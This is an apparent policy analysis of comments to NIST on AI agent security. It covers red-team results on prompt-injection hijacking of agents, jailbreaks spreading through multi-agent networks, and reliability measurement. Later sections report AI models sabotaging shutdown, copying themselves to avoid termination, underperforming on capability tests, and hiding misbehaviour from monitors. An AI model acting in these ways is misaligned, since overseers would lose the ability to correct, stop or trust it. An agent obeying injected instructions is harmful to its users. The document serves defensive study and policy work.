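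CAISI asked for concrete examples and case studies, but these filings supplied few. TechNet's 14-page filing contains no test results or accounts of an actual attack on an agent. CCIA misread a question about "negations" of an agent's unwanted actions. CAISI meant ways to cancel the actions' effects, but CCIA defined the term as how a model handles negative words.

### Outcomes instead of methods

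TechNet wants "performance-defining guidelines", in which NIST would describe results, such as preventing unauthorised tool use and making actions reversible, and developers would choose how to achieve them. CCIA asked for much the same. Both fear that a required design would soon be out of date and then keep companies from adopting something better.

Both associations cite aviation as a precedent. CCIA points to the US government's 2025 changes to its rules for light aircraft. Those changes replaced a weight limit with limits based on stall speed, the speed below which the wings can no longer hold the aircraft up. A manufacturer can therefore build a heavier plane if it still flies safely at low speed.

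But the aviation rules are binding, and a test pilot can measure stall speed. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of how well an agent resists manipulation, and TechNet itself calls evaluation one of the most "underdeveloped" areas of agent security. If NIST asked companies for "adequate resistance to prompt injection" now, a buyer could not tell which products had it. Least-privilege access, one of TechNet's proposed outcomes, is a method. The corresponding outcome would be a limit on the damage a hijacked agent can do.

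Until better tests exist, NIST may need to recommend some specific methods. It could let companies use other methods if they explain why those methods protect users equally well. This approach is less elegant than a pure performance standard, but it gives buyers something to check.

### BSA's four features

BSA described four features that make agents distinctive, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Suppose a federal agency's office copilot arranges job interviews for Lena, a human resources officer.

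- The copilot acts autonomously in the real world, so someone has to oversee it. A chatbot's mistake might misinform Lena, but the copilot can send a rejection to the wrong candidate.
- It switches between tools, which BSA says makes "static policy enforcement" difficult. Lena may want it to read personnel files and to send email, but not to email the files.
- It retains information over time, which exposes it to the memory poisoning that Anthropic described.
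- Its behaviour is non-deterministic, meaning that it can respond differently to the same request. BSA says this makes agents hard to control with "rule-based security controls".

The last point can be reconciled with Perplexity's argument for fixed rules outside the model if the rules set limits instead of prescribing steps. The agency can't list every sequence of actions the copilot might correctly use to book an interview, but it can block every email with a personnel file attached, however the copilot came to write it. Tool switching is the harder problem, because the copilot could copy a salary from a file into an ordinary sentence. A rule would then have to track information from one tool to the next.

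BSA mostly recommends established security practices. It wants businesses to know which agents they have, list their permissions, check the origins of the code they run on and monitor them in real time. It also asked NIST to study both identity verification for agents and "cryptographic chains of custody" that would document what each agent may do. Those requests resemble the OpenID Foundation's and suggest that BSA doesn't think existing frameworks are sufficient.

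### What the banks wanted

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reported that the banks asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance in a joint filing. They also wanted practical examples and sample methods for checking that controls work, which each bank could adapt to its own risks. Cybersecurity Dive quoted them as asking for these "without prescribing a single implementation approach".

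Banks have a particular reason to want both examples and flexibility. Government examiners already review how banks manage technology and suppliers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) told clients that NIST's non-binding frameworks frequently influence what supervisors expect, especially in finance. A bank can use a detailed NIST example to show an examiner that its approach is reasonable. But if NIST publishes only one example, an examiner may treat every other design as a problem.

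The banks' most specific request was for reference materials on "secure counterparty interactions", because more banks want agents to handle exchanges of assets. For example, one bank's agent might offer $5 million of government bonds to another bank's agent. The seller needs to know that the buying agent is authorized to commit its bank to that amount, and which message counts as final acceptance. The banks would also need to agree beforehand who bears the loss if an attacker hijacks either agent. NIST can help with the technical questions, but liability depends on contracts and law.

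The Independent Community Bankers of America filed separately on behalf of smaller banks. Its *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026) asks for guidance that reflects how community banks operate and for a "Know Your Agent" approach, which would let a bank establish which agent is acting, what it may do and who approved that authority. The name echoes "know your customer" rules, which require banks to check who their customers are.

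ICBA also wants NIST to treat agent systems as a higher-risk category of AI because they can act. TechNet would set the level of protection by what each agent does, so an agent that schedules meetings would need less than one that makes payments. TechNet's approach seems better for allocating effort. But a small bank with no AI specialists may find it easier to treat all agents as higher-risk at first than to assess every product its suppliers offer.

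### Adapting one control for an agent

An overlay is one way to extend a framework without replacing it. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an overlay starts from a baseline, which is a list of controls from SP 800-53. NIST has three security baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay can add or remove controls, fill in details that SP 800-53 leaves open and explain how to apply the result.

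Control AC-6 in the catalogue, least privilege, limits access to what "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" need for their assigned tasks. An agent is a process acting on behalf of a user, so AC-6 already covers Lena's copilot. But an agency could follow the wording and still be poorly protected. If Lena may open 3,000 personnel files, the agency might give the copilot the same access on the grounds that it is doing her job.

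NIST has not published an agent version of AC-6. The following table illustrates what an overlay could change.

| Question | For Lena | For her copilot |
|---|---|---|
| What access is necessary? | The systems her job requires | Four interviewers' calendars and one candidate's contact details |
| How long does it last? | Until she changes jobs | Until the interview is booked |
| When does the agency review it? | Once a year | Also after any change of model, instructions or tools |
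| What may programs she runs do? | No more than Lena may do | Usually much less than Lena may do |
| What does the agency log? | Her use of special privileges | Every tool the copilot uses, and for which request |

An overlay could also change which systems need AC-6. The control is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. Leaving it out may be reasonable for a simple program that displays public information. If an agency connects an agent to that program, strangers may be able to influence what the program does, so the overlay could require AC-6 there too.

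CCIA gives a simpler example of least privilege, in which an agent that reads reports cannot write or delete them. This restriction stops the agent from altering the reports but not from disclosing them, for instance in a web search query. An overlay therefore has to address what an agent's tools allow in combination, as well as each permission separately.

This is harder with several agents. Lena's copilot might not have access to personnel files but could ask a records agent for a candidate's telephone number. If the records agent sends the whole file, neither agent has exceeded its permissions, yet the copilot now has information it should not have. A multi-agent overlay could direct agencies to have the records agent check what the copilot is allowed to see and return only the number.

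The remaining difficulty is predicting what an agent will need, a problem the NCCoE also raised in its concept paper. An overlay can recommend balancing protection against convenience, but the agency will have to test its own copilot to find that balance.

### NIST's overlay project

NIST had started work on such overlays before CAISI issued its request. It created a page for the project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in July 2025 and published a concept paper on 14 August. NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single-agent systems, multi-agent systems and AI developers. Predictive AI uses data to estimate or classify something, such as whether a payment is suspicious. ExecutiveGov's example of an agent system was an enterprise copilot that creates calendar entries, much like Lena's.

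NIST began with the overlay for predictive AI. It released an annotated outline on 8 January 2026, the day CAISI's notice appeared, for discussion at a workshop the following week. It asked for initial feedback by 13 February so it could consider the suggestions for a first public draft.

The project then appears to have slowed. Digital Health Insights had reported that NIST expected to publish its first draft overlay for comment early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but the fiscal year ended without one appearing on the project page. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the agent overlays as proposed use cases and offers the predictive AI outline but no draft of either agent overlay. NIST renamed the project in the October update, following the president's order on terminology.

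NIST had proposed separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems nearly five months before CAISI asked its questions, so the CAISI comments cannot have prompted that plan. Commenters who asked for agent overlays were in effect supporting what NIST already intended to do. The comments also arrived after the initial feedback deadline for the predictive AI outline, which was not about agents.

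The filings could still have influenced which controls NIST chooses, how it adapts them or which overlay it writes next. BSA's point about memory, for example, could lead NIST to add guidance on what an agent may store and for how long. The filings could also have given NIST a reason to continue the project. But there is no draft to compare with them, and the project page does not mention the docket among the materials the overlays will draw on.

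Even a close match between a comment and the overlays would be hard to interpret, because NIST was also collecting suggestions for the overlays by email and in an open Slack channel, where participants could talk directly to the staff responsible. An association that wanted to change AC-6 could do so more directly there than through CAISI's docket. No one could credit a particular comment with a change unless NIST explained where the change came from or published the earlier versions.

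### What guidance costs a small developer

ACT warned that NIST could lock out small developers if it assumed they had the resources of a company that runs vast data centres. The Technology Policy Institute agreed that compliance costs burden smaller firms more.

If customers started to expect an independent security test before each major release, at $50,000 per test, a company with four releases a year would pay $200,000. That is a fifth of revenue for a small developer earning $1 million a year, but 0.002% for a company earning $10 billion. The small developer might release fewer updates to save money, which could leave its customers with known faults for longer.

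TechNet would reply that testing should scale with the agent's autonomy, its privileges and where the customer uses it. This would help a small company whose agent drafts advertisements, but it would do little for a six-person team whose agent pays invoices, because a customer can lose as much money through that team's product as through a large company's. Exempting developers because they are small would shift the risk to their customers.

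Cheaper ways to meet the same standard are more promising. TechNet and CCIA both want the government to support open-source testing software, partly to help smaller developers. They also recommend reference implementations, working examples that others can copy. A small developer would still have to pay skilled staff, but it would not have to design every test and control itself. It could also rent ready-made controls from a cloud company, although it would then depend more on a much larger business, perhaps one that sells a competing agent.

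Good guidance can save small developers money too. Without a common standard, 30 customers may send 30 different security questionnaires, and a small company has few people to answer them. If the customers accept one NIST-based assessment, the company can do most of that work once. Whether this saves more than the assessment costs depends on its length, which is a good reason for NIST to try a draft with small companies before finishing it.

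### When a voluntary standard favours a design

The Technology Policy Institute argues that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". Besides the legal and purchasing routes described earlier, it mentions insurers, who may use a NIST standard to decide which companies to cover. A developer could be legally free to ignore the standard but unable to buy insurance or sell to the government.

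The associations' filings support this argument. CCIA cites the Federal Trade Commission's explanation of how NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework fits with the commission's data security enforcement. TechNet asks CAISI to refer to agreed standards in guidance for government purchasing, and both associations want agencies to favour products that are secure by design. They oppose mandates but would be content for federal spending to put pressure on their competitors.

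The institute does not show how often voluntary frameworks become effectively compulsory, and "rarely" may overstate its case. A voluntary standard also lets a company use a better method and explain it to a customer or court, whereas under a legal requirement the company might have to wait for an agency to change the rule. That freedom is less useful to a small company, which may lack the lawyers or reputation to persuade a large buyer.

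The institute's worry about NIST choosing one design applies most clearly to agent identity. TechNet directly raised the effects on competition, although the institute says only ACT did. TechNet warned that "pay to play" identity systems, with costly certification or proprietary registries, could shut out start-ups and open-source projects and concentrate risk in a few suppliers. Like Anthropic, it also objected to intermediaries that block agents by default or charge them for access.

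TechNet proposes that NIST use interoperable open standards. For example, Lena's copilot could sign its requests to a conference venue's booking service, and the service could check the signature without buying anything from the copilot's maker. An open standard may still favour the companies that helped write it, since they will have compatible products first. But they would have much less power to keep others out if anyone could implement the standard for free and test compatibility without paying for a certificate.

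The institute says NIST should directly examine whether agent standards will harm competition. It does not claim that they will do so overall, because the market has so many kinds of company. CAISI's 24 questions include one on whether security problems hold back adoption, but none on how the remedies might affect competition.

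## Researchers and CAISI on measuring agent security

TechNet and CCIA wanted guidelines that state outcomes, which would require a way to tell whether a product achieves them. CAISI had already been working for a year on one part of this problem, measuring resistance to hijacking, when it issued the request for information.

### The hijacking experiments of January 2025

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent has an ordinary task, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out a harmful instruction hidden in what it reads.

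CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. In the simulated office, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office jobs and tested them on others, so an attack could not score well just by fitting one job. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not designed them for.

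The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% figure had shown only how well it resisted old attacks.

CAISI also repeated its attacks, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. Repetition evidently raised the success rate much more in some cases than in others, as it did in Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

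Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current products. The lesson that testers have to adapt their attacks to the system they are testing is still useful.

### The red-teaming competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, organised a much larger exercise, run as a competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* in March, the month CAISI's comment period closed, so the filings did not prompt the competition. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios.

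CAISI had a smaller role. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests. Three of the CAISI staff who co-wrote the paper, Maia Hamin, Neil Perry and Benjamin Edelman, also co-wrote the summary of the public comments with Riggs and colleagues, so they knew the measurement problem first-hand when they read the comments.

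Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded. A contestant could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. In most scenarios, the attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that hid it. Ordinary software checked the action, and an AI model judged the answer.

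At least one attack succeeded against every model. By the organisers' main measure, Claude Opus 4.5 did best and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successful attempts when the agent operated a computer screen | 1.1% | 16.2% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
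| Success of a saved set of winning attacks, rerun later | 2.5% | 45% |

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between resistance to attack and scores on a difficult science exam, and it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI had earlier reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were easier to hijack than leading American ones. In the competition, however, attacks succeeded most often against an American model, so buyers can't rely on country of origin either.

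Anthropic proposed the competition, advised on its design and came first. The organisers hid the models' names from contestants and shuffled them, which makes favouritism by contestants unlikely, but the scenarios could still happen to resemble one developer's training exercises. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the coding scenarios, which they built from records of real programming sessions. Those scenarios had the lowest success rate of the three types, at 2.5%.

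### What a single success rate leaves out

In the competition, 8,648 attacks succeeded, about 3.2% of all attempts. But contestants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among those submissions was about 12.8%.

The rule that attacks must be hidden from the user also lowers the measured success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline figure, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. If the office assistant from the earlier example paid a criminal and then mentioned the payment to its user, the competition would usually count the attack as a failure, even though the company might be unable to recover the money.

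The choice of attacks matters even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier competition in which contestants made 1.8 million attacks on agents powered by 22 models. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The researchers used the results to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, whose attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The benchmark's rate is so much higher because it builds on what the contestants learned, while the 3% figure includes all their failed ideas.

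For the same reason, the fall from 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 does not measure Anthropic's progress. CAISI's 81% is the success rate of the best attack the red-teamers found, whereas the 0.5% averages all contestants' attempts, including beginners'. Anthropic's models probably did improve, since nobody beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios despite about 12,000 attempts in total, but these two numbers don't measure by how much.

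Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack. Their attackers had unusual advantages, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked for filters outside the models to be switched off. But "upper bound" is too strong for an average over contestants of very different ability. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and a company might face an attacker that skilled.

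An average over malicious tasks can be just as misleading. CAISI's 57% average gave a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as the ransom attack described earlier. Suppose attackers can get one assistant to send a harmless email in half their attempts, but nothing worse, and can get another to pay a false $10,000 invoice in 1% of attempts. Attacks on the second succeed 50 times less often, but each attempt costs its user $100 on average. For this reason, CAISI recommended looking at each task separately. In its tests, the attack that got an agent to run a malicious program was especially worrying because it often worked and could enable many others.

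An agent can also achieve a low rate by doing very little. An assistant that ignores all incoming email won't follow instructions hidden in it, but it also won't pay emailed invoices. AgentDojo gives the agent a legitimate task in every test, so testers can also count how many tasks it finishes. CAISI's headline figures count only the harmful instructions, and a developer could improve such a score by making the agent refuse more work.

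### Repeatable tests and realistic ones

Besides realistic test environments, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wanted "repeatable methods" to measure both resistance to prompt injection and reliability. The Technology Policy Institute groups Google's call for agent benchmarks with other requests for shared infrastructure.

Repeatability conflicts with CAISI's main finding. Results are easy to compare if every laboratory uses the same saved attacks, but developers can train against those attacks and real attackers will switch to new ones. Having each laboratory invent its own attacks keeps the tests current, but a difference in scores may then reflect the skill of the testers.

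One compromise is to standardise the test conditions but not the attacks. Every tester could get the same 200 attempts per scenario, the same access to the agent and the same definition of success, but would be free to write new attacks. Testers could also run a fixed set of old attacks to check that an update had not reopened a known weakness. Dziemian and colleagues plan something similar, with regular competitions using new scenarios and the latest models. They have published their test environment but keep most of the winning attacks private, which protects users but makes independent checking harder.

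Even a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks needs maintenance. CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo before they could use it. Another widely used benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. An agent that correctly refuses a refund looks unreliable if the answer key lists the refund as correct. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge. If NIST endorsed a benchmark, it would need staff to keep correcting it for as long as companies cited the scores.

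A more realistic test doesn't always produce a higher attack success rate. The competition's coding scenarios were probably its most realistic, and attacks succeeded least often in them. A realistic test is still more useful to a company that wants to know how secure its own agent is, because a test of the bare model leaves out the agent's tools, permissions and filters.

### Princeton on reliability

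An AI agent can lose money even when nobody attacks it. Researchers from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and AI Lab asked CAISI for standard ways to evaluate agents' reliability. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, and contrasted this with the reliability of today's agents.

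Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a separate paper from the same university, show what such an evaluation could look like. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields in which failures can kill people, and divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails or the user phrases a request differently.
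- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

To measure consistency, they run each task several times and find the proportion *p* of runs that succeed. The score for the task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because its user at least knows what to expect. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish consistent failures from random ones. An assistant that always pays domestic invoices correctly and always fails on foreign ones is much easier to manage than one that fails just as often at random, because the company can give the foreign invoices to a person.

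Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks still scores 0.99. Averaging that score with the others would make the harm even harder to see.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using τ-bench and a set of general research tasks. Newer models were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The agents usually handled tool failures well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

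The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and an AI model judged the safety violations. It also explicitly excluded deliberate attacks. A company could therefore learn from a good score how an agent copes with ordinary variation, but very little about how it would handle deliberate attacks.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If an agent must get every step right, and the steps fail independently of each other, its chance of finishing correctly is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for each step. For a 50-step task:

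| Success per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95% |
| 99.999% | 0.99999⁵⁰ ≈ 99.95% |

An agent that reaches the bottom of Princeton's range on each step would still fail about one 50-step task in 20. To complete 99.9% of such tasks, it could fail on only about one step in 50,000, and to complete 99.999%, only one in five million.

The unit of a reliability target matters as much as the percentage. For a control system that has to work all year, 99.9% allows almost nine hours of failure and 99.999% allows about five minutes. For an agent that handles separate requests, the same percentages allow one failure in 1,000 requests and one in 100,000. A guideline that asked for "99.9% reliability" without saying whether it meant steps, tasks or hours would be easy to misread.

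Proving such levels takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive successes on tasks that represent real use. For a success rate of 99.999%, the tester needs about 300,000. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 165 general research tasks five times per model under normal conditions, for a total of 825 runs per model. That is enough to compare models but not to certify one at even the lowest of these levels. A power company could test a narrow agent 300,000 times in simulation, but the results would be meaningful only if the simulation were realistic enough.

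Even without an attacker, errors at different steps are only approximately independent. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, which makes long tasks safer than the table suggests. They can also save a wrong figure early and rely on it in every later step, which makes long tasks riskier. Failures may also cluster in one type of task. An agent that handles 99 kinds of invoice perfectly and always fails on the hundredth would complete 99% of an even mix of all 100 kinds, however many steps each invoice took.

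### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The independence assumption is no longer even a useful approximation when there is an attacker. The 50-step calculation treats failures as random events that could happen at any step, but a criminal who wants the assistant to pay a false invoice looks for the one step where it reads outside text and concentrates on that. Handling the other 49 steps perfectly only helps the payment go through.

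Attackers can also reuse attacks that work. About 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded while contestants were still searching for attacks. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. A company that multiplied 0.5% by the number of malicious emails it expected would badly underestimate its losses once an attacker found an attack that worked and sent it 1,000 times.

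A successful attack may also work in other scenarios and against other models. One contestant wrote a group of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. If 100 companies use the same model, their agents may therefore all fail in the same week, even if each company tested its own agent and found it reliable.

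This weakens a common argument for using one model to check another. If two models each missed 1% of attacks independently, both would miss only one in 10,000. But an attack that gets past the first is much more likely than average to get past the second. The competition tested models as agents, not checkers, so its results don't show exactly how large this effect would be. A spending limit in ordinary software can also fail, but its failures are less likely to coincide with the model's.

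Reliability and security therefore need separate tests. Testers can estimate how often an agent will make mistakes on its own by running it repeatedly on normal work. To estimate how well it resists an attacker, they need to have people or programs attack it and learn from each failed attempt, and to report how much time and access those attackers had.

### What developers disclose

Customers can use such measurements only if developers publish them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used general-purpose agents. The Technology Policy Institute lists the paper as an attachment to a comment in CAISI's docket about the index.

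The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, including eight on safety and evaluation. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine agents had published task performance scores, often without any safety results.

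The gaps were largest among the products that companies buy to automate their work. About two-thirds of the safety entries for these agents were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Developers of the workplace agents usually offered certificates of compliance with general security standards, which cover matters such as data handling but may not involve testing the agent against hostile text. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, says a security firm tested its Breeze agents, but it publishes neither the method nor the results.

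Perplexity's advice to CAISI was more detailed than its public documentation. It recommended isolating agents in a virtual machine or container, but Staufer and colleagues found no description of a sandbox and no published safety tests for Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent. Perplexity may use these controls without describing them.

The researchers read public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so an empty entry anywhere in the index shows only that they found no disclosure. Some developers share results privately with large customers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments.

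Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to set structured requirements. The trade associations would disagree. The index shows that reputation and customer demand had not led developers to report enough by the end of 2025, but it doesn't show whether a mandate would produce better information. If a rule required developers to publish an attack success rate without specifying the attacks or the number of attempts, a developer could comply by trying each of last year's attacks on its agent only once.

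## Policy institutes and civil society on what the notice left out

CAISI wrote its notice mainly for people who build, deploy or test agents. Several policy and research organisations argued in their comments about what the notice should cover. They disagreed over whether agent security can be separated from an agent's behaviour and from people's control over it. They also raised harm to people who never chose to use the agent, and asked whether voluntary guidance is enough to produce secure products.

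### Agents as insiders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from AI, took the broadest view. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) warned on the institute's behalf of a "synthetic insider threat", meaning an agent that pursues the wrong goals with access its owner has legitimately given it. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might copy a few more patient files each week than it needs, and keep a login that a doctor lent it for one task. Intrusion-detection software would not flag this, because each step is within the agent's permissions. Mallah wants organisations to treat such a build-up of data and access as a warning sign even if the agent has broken no rule. They would first have to know how much an honest agent accumulates, since many companies buy agents partly because they retain information.

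Mallah's main evidence comes from laboratory tests. He reports that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, saw OpenAI's o3 model sabotage shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. He also cites experiments in which models copied themselves to avoid termination or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. He wants NIST to treat such behaviour as "a baseline, not a tail scenario", which goes further than the evidence, because the experiments show what some models can do in situations researchers set up, but not how often an agent in a hospital would behave this way. They better support his narrower request that evaluators check whether an agent behaves differently when it detects a test.

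The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes no institutional positions, so its filing gives only its authors' views. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) consider both resistance to attack and alignment essential. A misaligned model, which doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended, can act like a hijacked agent even when no outsider is involved. They cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated requests. This is good evidence against a clean separation between security and alignment, because a narrow security fault in the training material changed the model's general behaviour.

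*Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from Princeton University's reliability researchers, argues that an agent can threaten security without an attacker or a misaligned goal. Its example is an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. The response counts this as a vulnerability because the airline is enforcing its own rules inconsistently. The argument works for refunds, which change the airline's accounts, but if every unreliable output were a security problem, the term would cover almost any fault in an AI product.

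Support for a broad view of security extended beyond people worried about AI catastrophe. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) praised NIST for recognising that safety and security are "inextricably linked". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" and asked for behavioural safety to become a distinct security domain. The Box Commons, which builds credentials for agent safety, would benefit from this change.

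The Competitive Enterprise Institute reads the notice more accurately. NIST's third class of risk already covers misaligned models if their behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that sabotages its own shutdown program meets that condition because it alters a system without permission. The condition also makes assessment easier, since an assessor can check whether an agent changed a file or leaked a secret but has no accepted test for whether it is aligned. Mallah himself lists detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, as an unsolved research problem. However, under CAISI's approach, an assessor who looks only for damage may discover a misaligned agent late.

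### Whether people can still take control

FLI's objection is stronger when it concerns whether people can still manage without the agent. An organisation may keep the right to shut down an agent but lose the ability to exercise that right. As Mallah puts it, "Nominal authority is not functional capacity." After two years with its scheduling agent, the hospital might have no one left who can arrange clinics by hand. Switching the agent off would then mean cancelling hundreds of appointments, so managers would hesitate even if they suspected a fault.

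Until someone tries to switch it off, this agent has not damaged any data or system, so CAISI's three security goals do not capture the problem. Mallah's evidence comes from industrial automation, where operators' manual skills have declined, not from organisations that use AI agents. The comparison is plausible, and a hospital could test for the problem cheaply by running one clinic without the agent every few months.

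The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents more than 270 North American research organisations, was also concerned about lost expertise in the comment it wrote with its subcommittee, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). In *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) warn, without giving figures, that companies replacing programmers with AI may lose the people who understand the code it writes well enough to check it.

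Their request is more useful than a general call to keep a "human in the loop". For agents that write software, they want NIST to specify:

- which people are accountable, such as a code owner and a security reviewer;
- when one of them must review or approve the agent's work;
- what records must show about where the code came from and what the agent changed;
- how to measure whether the oversight is adequate.

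The last item matters most, because a company can appoint a reviewer who approves everything. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and shows a person three of them, which they call an "illusion of oversight". They want developers to build in fixed approval criteria, since most users will not write their own. Princeton University adds that agents need to be more reliable when no one checks their work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a good assistant to a programmer who reads its code, but dangerous if it manages a database unattended.

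Mallah would let monitoring software shut an agent down, because an agent may do damage before a person can respond to an alert. As with other automated responses, a false alarm could itself do harm. In a September 2025 report, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommended monitoring that can either halt an agent or refer the matter to a person. It warned that monitoring could cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that badly calibrated systems might overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Partnership on AI and Georgetown's CSET both told CAISI that standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

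The filings disagree about how hard it is to keep such records. Greenstadt and colleagues say there is currently no way to audit an agent's actions. Mallah says tamper-evident logs are largely missing from consumer products, but companies face no technical barrier to adding them. Both are partly right, because the hospital can record that its agent cancelled an appointment, but finding out why is much harder. Hayum and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour is distributed across billions of parameters, so an investigator cannot trace a decision to one line of code.

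Mallah wants logs to include the plans that an agent considered as well as its actions. Logging plans would help only if the model's written reasoning accurately reflects them. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which developers penalised a model for "bad thoughts" that a monitor had caught. The model kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. So developers who log plans also have to be careful about training the model on what the logs reveal.

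### When many agents interact

CAISI asked about threats unique to multi-agent systems but did not make the question a priority. FLI and CNAS treat the subject as central, because testing each agent separately may miss what happens when agents interact.

The CNAS filing describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues planted a jailbreak in the memory of one agent in a simulated network of a million. The agents talked in random pairs and passed the jailbreak on, and after 27 to 31 rounds it had reached every agent. That is close to the fastest possible spread, since even if the number of affected agents had doubled every round, it would have taken 20 rounds to pass a million. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are less uniform. A hospital's agents talk mostly to a few others, which would slow the spread and give staff a place to stop it.

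Agents may also cause trouble without an attack. Piatti and colleagues had 15 models share resources such as a lake full of fish, and only two of the models managed them sustainably. Mallah cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He reports that its members created a "religion", hired people and produced malware that nobody had intended. But people had set up those agents and could instruct them, so it is hard to know how much resulted from the agents' interaction alone.

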